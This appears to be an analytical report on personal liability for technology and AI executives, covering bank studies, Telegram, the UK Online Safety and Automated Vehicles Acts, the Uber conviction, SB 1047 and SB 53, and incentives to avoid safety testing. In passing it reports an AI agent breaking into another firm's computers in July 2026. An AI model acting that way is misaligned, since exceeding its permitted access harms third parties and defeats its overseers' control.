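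*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, examines banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under new laws protecting a wife's money from her husband's creditors borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to break lending rules. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was wealthy, as one would expect if the protected money was the reason. The study found no sign that the extra risk had brought more investment to the surrounding counties.

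*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, by Felipe Aldunate and colleagues (2021), compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring American states during the Great Depression. In some of those states, shareholders of a failed bank had to pay in extra money. It found that banks without this rule were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble.

These studies measured failures and losses, which are a much more direct measure of harm prevented than the number of safety staff. But the bankers and shareholders risked money, which they were almost certain to lose if the bank collapsed. A technology executive who might go to prison after a long investigation faces a far less predictable penalty.

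Britain's Senior Managers Regime is more like the proposals for AI. Since March 2016, each senior banker has had a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. Regulators can fine or ban a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of seven years, but no one seems to have been prosecuted for it.

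In an evaluation published in 2020 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two bank regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its policy works, and there was no similar group of banks outside the regime to compare them with.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620, one of the few penalties on an individual. He had not properly checked that the main supplier was prepared for TSB's 2018 move to a new computer system. The system was not ready, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators also fined the bank £48.65 million. To fine Abarca, the Authority did not have to prove a crime or show that he wanted the system to fail.

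### Inspections and ordinary fines

Studies of workplace safety and pollution usually find that companies respond to the chance of getting caught. In California, officials choose some workplaces at random for safety inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared these with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims by 26% more, without any threat of imprisonment. Random selection makes this one of the most convincing results in the field.

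Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on deterring corporate crime and found little consistent effect from punishment alone, but better results when it was combined with inspections and advice.

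Most countries prosecute individual managers too rarely for comparable studies, so this research cannot rule out that such prosecutions improve safety further. It does suggest that a government with limited money would prevent more harm by hiring people who can test AI systems than by lengthening prison sentences. In Korea, too, the clearest improvement came with more inspections.

### Telegram after Durov's arrest

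The most striking change by a technology company came after French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024 over crimes committed by its users. Telegram's own figures show how many police requests for user data it answered that year:

| Country | Before or around the arrest | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 4 requests from January to March, 6 from April to June, 210 from July to September | 673 from October to December |
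| United States | 14 from January to September | About 900 for the whole year |

In September 2024, a month after the arrest, Telegram also changed its privacy policy. It had promised to hand over phone numbers and IP addresses only for terrorism suspects, and it extended the policy to other criminal suspects.

Durov owns the company, so he bears the full cost of any change that drives users away. Even a founder with 20% of the shares was very hard to influence in the AI example. Durov's case suggests that a rich founder may value freedom at much more than €50m, or that answering the police costs little compared with €40m of safety work, and probably both.

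The figures do not isolate the effect of the threat to Durov personally, because the investigation also threatened Telegram's business. The number of requests Telegram answers also depends on how many valid ones it receives, and police who had given up on Telegram may have started asking again. Durov said the increase in Europe came from authorities using the correct channel under the Digital Services Act. That may explain part of the French increase but not the American one. Answering more requests also does not necessarily prevent crime, since drug dealers and child abusers may move to another service.

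### Ofcom's finding on children

Ofcom's 2026 research found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's duties to protect them took effect, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told witnesses at a hearing on 3 November. Companies had spent money on age checks and other measures in the meantime, so spending should not be treated as proof of safety.

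The witnesses, who had all worked on the Act, offered several explanations. Jeremy Wright, a former minister, said that online harms keep multiplying, so the Act might have had some success even if exposure had not changed. The legal scholar Lorna Woods pointed out that enforcement was just beginning. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft Act, blamed Ofcom for reading its powers too narrowly, particularly on whether platforms must look for illegal content before anyone complains.

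All of this is weak evidence about personal liability. An executive risks prosecution over children's safety only after the company has defied a final order, and there seems to have been no such prosecution. The finding covers the whole Act, and there was no comparable group of British children whom the Act didn't protect. We therefore can't conclude that the threat of prison has failed, or that it changed Telegram's attitude to the police.

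Tsetis, the supplements entrepreneur, writes that personal liability makes an executive willing to slow down or say no even when money is at stake. This is believable, but it is one founder's account of his own conduct, and founders whose companies cut corners are unlikely to write a similar article.

### Too much caution

An executive who can go to prison for allowing something harmful, but not for blocking something harmless, has a reason to block too much. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that if courts sometimes mistakenly convict people who met the standard, employees will spend too much on precautions or give up useful activities altogether.

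Suppose the image tool handles 100 million edits a month, of which a million are attempts to undress someone. One filter lets through 300 fake nudes and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the other edits, or 99,000. A stricter one lets through 30 but wrongly refuses 2%, or almost two million. Some victims' advocates would still choose the stricter filter, and 270 fewer victims a month is a serious argument for it. But a vice-president who fears prison would choose it without considering the customers whose edits it wrongly refuses.

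A company whose image editor blocks too much loses customers, and wanting them back gives it a reason to correct the problem. A social network has less reason to restore a lawful but unpopular political post, because losing one angry user barely affects its business. The best reply to the objection that liability causes over-removal is to define the safeguard in advance, as Ofcom must when it orders a company to take particular steps. An executive who has done what the order requires gets no legal benefit from blocking more. If the duty is vague and the penalty is prison, executives can't tell how much blocking is enough, and there is a real danger that they will remove too much.

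### Scapegoats and recruits

Executives may try to shift the blame to somebody else. Korean companies responded to the Act by appointing chief safety officers, but investigators saw this as an attempt to protect the chief executive, whom they still tended to pursue, according to Asia Economy's *KCCI Proposes Step-by-Step Response Measures for Major Industrial Accidents*. A law that clearly identifies the top manager can therefore stop a company from passing liability down to junior staff.

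Liability under the Act does not always reach the person with the most power. Two days after the Act took effect, a quarry belonging to the Sampyo group collapsed and killed three workers. Prosecutors charged the group's chairman, who they said had approved a dangerous digging method to increase output. According to Asia Economy, the court found too little evidence of this and noted that a separate chief executive ran the company's safety organisation and its budget. A founder who controls an AI company through shares could make the same arrangement.

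The remedy is to hold liable the people who controlled the important decisions, such as setting the safety budget or stopping the launch. Britain's banking regime helps identify them because managers' responsibilities are put in writing before anything goes wrong. These written statements are less useful if a founder overrules the named manager in private.

Personal liability may also discourage experienced people from working at companies with dangerous products. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen (2021) studied independent directors in India after an unexpected event showed how much personal liability the law placed on them. More directors left their boards, especially experts and those at companies with a high risk of legal trouble.

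Independent directors are part-time and usually earn little from each board, so they give up less by leaving than a full-time safety lead would. Companies can pay more for a risky job, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example, but it would be simpler not to create the risk. A safety lead who advises against a launch and is overruled should not be liable for it. This rule might even give the safety lead more influence, because the executive who ignored the advice would have to answer for the decision.

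### Insurance and indemnities

A personal fine deters an executive much less if someone else pays it. Suppose the law replaced prison in the AI example with a personal fine of €50m, and an insurer covered 80% of it. The executive with 1% of the shares would then lose €10m, and the chance of conviction needed to make the safety work worthwhile would rise from about 10% without insurance to 52% with it.

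Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance weakens deterrence less when the insurer can see how careful the customer is. If the insurer can inspect the company's tests and charges less when the safety work is done, the executive or the company still saves money by doing it. If it cannot, insurance makes carelessness cheaper. Insurers have long experience with fire doors and sprinklers but very little with AI systems that change every few months, so they may charge careful and careless companies almost the same.

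British law forbids a company to reimburse a director's criminal fine. The Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator, also forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff. But a company or its insurer can usually pay an executive's legal fees while a case is under way. Such payments weaken deterrence slightly, but without them the cost of a trial could ruin an innocent executive.

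A company can also pay an executive more in advance for accepting the risk. This does not weaken the incentive, because the executive receives the same salary whether or not they do the safety work, and still suffers the whole penalty if convicted. A secret promise of €50m on release from prison would weaken it, because the payment would offset the penalty. Courts would probably refuse to enforce the promise, but a board might pay anyway out of gratitude, perhaps as a consulting fee. A legislature that wants the threat of punishment to work would have to ban these payments too.

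## False statements, hidden risks and the effect on disclosure

Personal liability can change what executives write down as well as what they spend. A law that punishes them for lying about a risk gives them a reason to report it accurately, but one that punishes them for having known about a risk may discourage them from having anyone look for it.

### False answers to Ofcom

The British government originally wanted executives to be criminally liable only for offences involving information, and the offence of ignoring Ofcom's orders came later. Global Partners Digital (2023), a group that works on human rights online, traces the original position to the government's consultations on the law. In 2019 ministers asked whether social media managers should face wider criminal sanctions, but recognised that it would be hard to decide which roles to include.

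Section 109 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies when Ofcom formally demands information from a company. The company commits an offence if it:

- fails to provide the information;
- gives an answer that is false in an important respect, knowing this or being reckless about it;
- encrypts the information to stop Ofcom from understanding it;
- suppresses, destroys or alters the information to keep it from Ofcom.

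Ofcom can also make the company name a senior manager who should be able to ensure that it complies. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the named manager is guilty if the company commits one of these offences and the manager "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The maximum penalty is a fine if the company fails to answer, and two years in prison for the other offences. A manager who did not know the company had named them has a defence.

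The prosecutor need not prove that the named manager knew the answer was false. Suppose Ofcom demands every test result for the image tool, and the company names the vice-president who approved the launch. The head of compliance, who is also a senior manager, removes the 3% result from the reply to keep it from Ofcom. The company is guilty, and the vice-president may be too if they approved the reply without asking the safety team whether it was complete.

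If the company had never tested the tool, it could truthfully have told Ofcom so. Ofcom can require a company to generate information it does not have, but only if Ofcom knows what to ask for. These offences therefore punish a company that hides a test result but not one that avoids testing.

### Self-driving vehicles

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles is stricter. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company responsible for such vehicles commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to give required safety information. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone knew the information was false. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

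Remaining ignorant of a system's risks is a poor way to avoid liability. A company that tells the government its cars can detect pedestrians at night, without having tested them at night, would struggle to prove due diligence if the statement turned out to be false.

The company must nominate an individual to be responsible for the information. Under section 26 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person is guilty of the company's offence unless they prove that they were diligent themselves. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived at it (*Liability of senior manager*, 2024). The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill Explanatory Notes* state that the individual must agree to the nomination, and argue that designating someone will "engender a culture of accountability". The maximum sentence is five years.

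The maximum rises to 14 years if someone dies or suffers serious injury. The prosecutor must show that accurate information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then caused the death or injury. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the government would have taken the car off the road if it had known. Instead, the defendant must prove that the false or missing information no longer had a significant effect on the risk. This makes causation easier to prove than in a homicide case.

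It is less clear whether a nominated individual could face the 14-year maximum. The aggravated offence covers a "person" who has committed the basic offence, and section 26 makes the nominated individual guilty of that basic offence. But the explanatory notes describe the aggravated offence of giving false information as one committed by the company. Only the aggravated offence of destroying or suppressing information clearly covers any individual. According to TaxiPoint, Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, described a "duty of candour" on companies and their senior managers, with a possible aggravated offence, but did not settle whether nominated individuals could face the maximum.

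These sections are not yet in force. CMS expects the government to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged no individual. Under the British Act, the nominated individual would have had to prove diligence or face conviction. The aggravated offence would not have applied to the pedestrian's injuries, because the company filed the report after the crash.

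### Signing the accounts

The best-known personal certificate is the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires top executives to attach to periodic financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully. Executives must also certify that the company has procedures for bringing important information to their attention, which makes it harder for them to stay deliberately uninformed.

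The signature does not prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial over such a certificate. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs admitted taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

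An AI company's periodic reports describe its main risks, so an executive who approves a statement that the company knows of no serious safety failures could face charges if an internal report describes one. Prosecutors can bring such a case under ordinary fraud law, even at a private company. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors about what its technology could do, but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. The case shows that it can be much easier to punish a lie to investors than harm to the people who used the product.

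### The Uber conviction

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, is the clearest example of a technology executive convicted of concealment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating a 2014 breach of Uber's data. Sullivan testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

Hackers breached Uber again in October 2016 by a similar method, according to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also took the details of 57 million customers. Sullivan and his colleagues traced the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as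 research. Nobody at Uber told the FTC, and Sullivan approved further statements that the data were encrypted. He also misled the new chief executive, who discovered the truth in 2017, fired him and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony one knows was committed. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation but warned that the next executive to do the same should expect prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal (U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026)).

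Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeal court did not need to decide this, because Uber did have a duty and the jury must have found that he caused the company to break it. An executive can therefore be liable even when the reply to the regulator is in the company's name. The non-disclosure agreement did not help him either, because Uber could not retrospectively authorise a crime.

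Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not failing to prevent it. An executive who reported a similar breach promptly would have committed neither offence.

Obstruction and misprision charges would not cover every hidden AI failure, because obstruction requires a federal proceeding that the defendant knows about and misprision requires a felony. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and an executive keeps it secret. There may be no felony to conceal if no person intended the intrusion, and there is no proceeding to obstruct if no federal agency is investigating the company. To punish that kind of secrecy, legislators would need to create a duty to report the incident and a penalty for not reporting it.

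### California's perjury clause

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, originally would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to certify each year that they were complying with the bill's safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California.

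Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Critics claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this false in an open letter to the two firms. Wiener was right about what the clause said, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and an honest mistake about a model's safety does not meet that standard.

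But a better argument against the bill than the one critics used most is that it could lead officers to discourage engineers from emailing their concerns. The bill called for developers to judge future risks, on which engineers often disagree. An officer might expect that, if a model later caused a disaster, a prosecutor could use an engineer's worried email to argue that the officer never believed the certificate.

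In August 2024 legislators replaced the perjury penalty with civil ones, before the bill reached the governor. The laws that followed have kept to that approach:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
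| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Prison for executives | None | None |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless a company makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Its penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for one violation can't exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. The reporting duty is also narrow. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but might not have had to report the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody.

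### When ignorance is cheaper

A test report can be the main evidence of what an executive knew. Suppose an executive values avoiding prison at €50m, as in the earlier calculation about safety spending. Testing a product and fixing the problems found reduces the chance of serious harm from 10% to 4%. But the tests also leave a written record of the remaining risks, so a court is much more likely to convict the executive if the harm still happens.

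| Executive's choice | Chance of harm | Chance of conviction after a harm | Expected cost to the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, fix and keep records | 4% | 20% | €0.4m |
| Don't test | 10% | 2% | €0.1m |
| Don't test, where failing to test is an offence | 10% | 20% | €1m |

The expected cost is the product of the two chances and €50m. Without a duty to test, the executive is better off not testing, even though the public then faces two and a half times the risk. If failing to test is itself an offence, and this raises the chance of conviction to 20%, not testing has a higher expected cost for the executive than testing.

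The result depends heavily on how courts treat careful executives. If courts convicted only 5% of executives who tested and fixed problems, testing would cost €0.1m, the same as not testing, and at lower conviction rates it would cost less. A judge who sees test records as proof of care can solve much of the problem, but a jury that has just heard about a death may see them as proof that the executive knew of the risk.

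Like the earlier calculation, this one leaves out lost customers and damages claims. Most engineers also want their product to work. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest for rare harms to people who are not customers, such as those whose photographs users put through the image tool.

Jennifer Arlen made a similar argument about companies in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company polices its employees, it deters some crimes but uncovers others, which helps prosecutors punish the company. Suppose that without policing, employees commit ten crimes and the authorities discover one. With policing, employees commit only six, but the authorities discover three. If the fine is €10m per crime discovered, policing costs the company an extra €20m in fines. Doubling the fine raises this to €40m, giving the company even more reason not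 to police its employees.

Arlen modeled fines on companies, but her reasoning applies at least as well to an executive who decides what to test and could go to prison over the results. She considered several solutions, including smaller penalties for companies that police themselves properly and limits on using what they find as evidence against them.

### Evidence from Meta and the security industry

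The most detailed evidence that liability can suppress research concerns Meta. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that the lawyers had discouraged researchers from collecting evidence that children under 13 were using the products. They also alleged that the company had deleted an interview in which a teenager in Germany said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

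A month later, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta called these ordinary conversations between lawyers and clients, and said nobody had deleted any findings. Williams was deciding whether Meta could keep the documents confidential, not whether it had broken the law, so her finding required less proof than a criminal conviction would.

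Meta was facing civil lawsuits, which could not send its executives to prison. The case is good evidence that some lawyers see safety research as a legal danger, but it does not show that criminal liability would make this problem worse. Criminal liability might do so, since executives would fear prison as well as damages, but it might also make lawyers much more reluctant to advise anyone to delete an interview.

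The case against the software company SolarWinds is closer to personal liability. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a civil fraud case against its security chief, Timothy Brown, over statements about the company's security. The case relied partly on internal messages and presentations in which staff had criticised that security. Other security chiefs warned that people would stop writing such criticism down. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, after Brown had spent two years defending himself.

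Three cybersecurity companies, Proofpoint, BlackFog and Splunk, have paid for surveys about liability since Sullivan's conviction:

| Who paid | Year published | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | 2024 | 1,600 security chiefs in 16 countries | 66% worried about personal liability, up from 62% a year earlier |
| BlackFog | 2024 | 400 technology decision-makers in the US and UK | 70% said cases against security chiefs had worsened their view of the job; 34% called the trend a "no-win" situation |
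| Splunk | 2025 | 600 people, including 500 security chiefs | 21% of the security chiefs said somebody had pressed them not to report a compliance problem |

All three companies sell security products and stand to gain when security chiefs are anxious. The surveys measured worry, not behaviour, and none compared what security chiefs reported before and after the Sullivan case, so they can't show that the conviction reduced disclosure. Splunk's result even suggests a benefit, since a security chief whose boss wants to hide a breach can now reply that Sullivan was convicted for hiding one.

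### Reporting mistakes in aviation

The best-known alternative to blaming people for mistakes comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

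The United States responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous incidents to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

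Such protection quickly changed behaviour in Denmark. In 2001 its parliament let aviation staff report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment, if they did so promptly and had not caused an accident or acted deliberately. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic control service wrote that it received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Mistakes can hardly have increased that much, so controllers must previously have left nearly all of them unreported.

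More reports do not necessarily mean fewer crashes, though unreported problems are difficult to fix. A bigger problem is that these systems were built for staff who make honest mistakes, most of whom have little to gain by risking passengers' lives. An AI executive may become much richer by launching a dangerous product early. Protection like Denmark's would be better suited to an engineer who accidentally gives an AI agent internet access than to the vice-president who read the 3% result and launched the image tool anyway.

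### Comparing the remedies

A legal duty to test removes the advantage of ignorance, as the third row of the calculation shows. Baroness Kidron's rejected clauses would have created a similar duty for chatbots by making it a crime to supply one without a risk assessment. The main weakness is that a company can comply by running a bad test. If a superficial test finds almost nothing, the chance of harm might fall only to 9% and the chance of conviction stay at 2%. This would cost the executive €0.09m, less than any choice in the table. The law therefore has to define an adequate test, and regulators need people who can recognise one. This costs money and reduces flexibility, because companies may keep running the prescribed tests after new models have made them obsolete.

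A duty to report works better alongside a duty to test, so legislators should be more careful with a duty that only requires companies to report what they know. In 2012 Polinsky and Shavell compared mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks and found that companies may choose to learn less when they must disclose everything they learn, because they cannot keep bad results to themselves.

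Reporting can also conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors had unfairly used answers that government inspectors had forced Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of Guinness, to give. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, according to the UK Parliament notes, if someone makes a statement in response to an official demand, prosecutors generally cannot use it against them, except on charges such as giving false information. This protection does not seem to cover test reports that existed before the demand, and it does not stop prosecutors from using one manager's answers against another.

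A broader rule could prevent prosecutors from using any safety test against the executive who ordered it. If this cut the chance of conviction after testing from 20% to 2%, testing and fixing would cost the executive €0.04m, less than half the cost of not testing. But the rule would also protect an executive who ordered a test, read an alarming result and ignored it. In the image-tool case, the prosecutor would lose the best evidence that the vice-president knew. A fairer version would protect only executives who acted on the results, though lawyers would then argue over whether an executive had done enough.

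Another way to learn from failures is to separate investigation from punishment. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors to investigate what caused an incident, not who was to blame. They will be able to demand evidence, and anyone who discloses their information without permission can go to prison. Police can still investigate the same crash, so the public may pay for two investigations and victims may wait longer for the facts.

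Leniency for people who come forward keeps more of the threat of punishment. The US Justice Department's antitrust division has long offered immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, and usually to its cooperating executives as well. Members have a strong reason to confess because another may do so first. A developer that hides a fault in its model has no such rival who could confess first, but it might still come forward if it expected an inspection. In a study of American environmental violations, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

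By the earlier calculation, leniency would make testing worthwhile only if it cut a careful executive's chance of conviction below 5%. It also creates a conflict within the company, because managers may try to stop the company from reporting anything if it can escape prosecution by handing over evidence against them. Offering leniency to both the company and its managers would solve this, but victims could then see the people responsible go unpunished because they confessed early enough.

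Whistleblower protection makes deliberate ignorance riskier for executives, since an engineer can testify that a vice-president refused to allow a test. If this protection raised the chance of convicting an executive who did not test from 2% to more than 8%, testing would become the better choice for the executive, even without a new duty. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

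Protection alone may not be enough, because whistleblowing can ruin a person's career even if they keep their job. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Rewards also attract weak claims, which cost money to investigate.

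Whistleblowing can make companies more secretive as well. After Frances Haugen leaked thousands of Facebook's internal documents in 2021, the company closed some of its internal safety discussions to most employees. That made another leak less likely, but probably also made it harder for engineers elsewhere in the company to learn about problems in products they were building.
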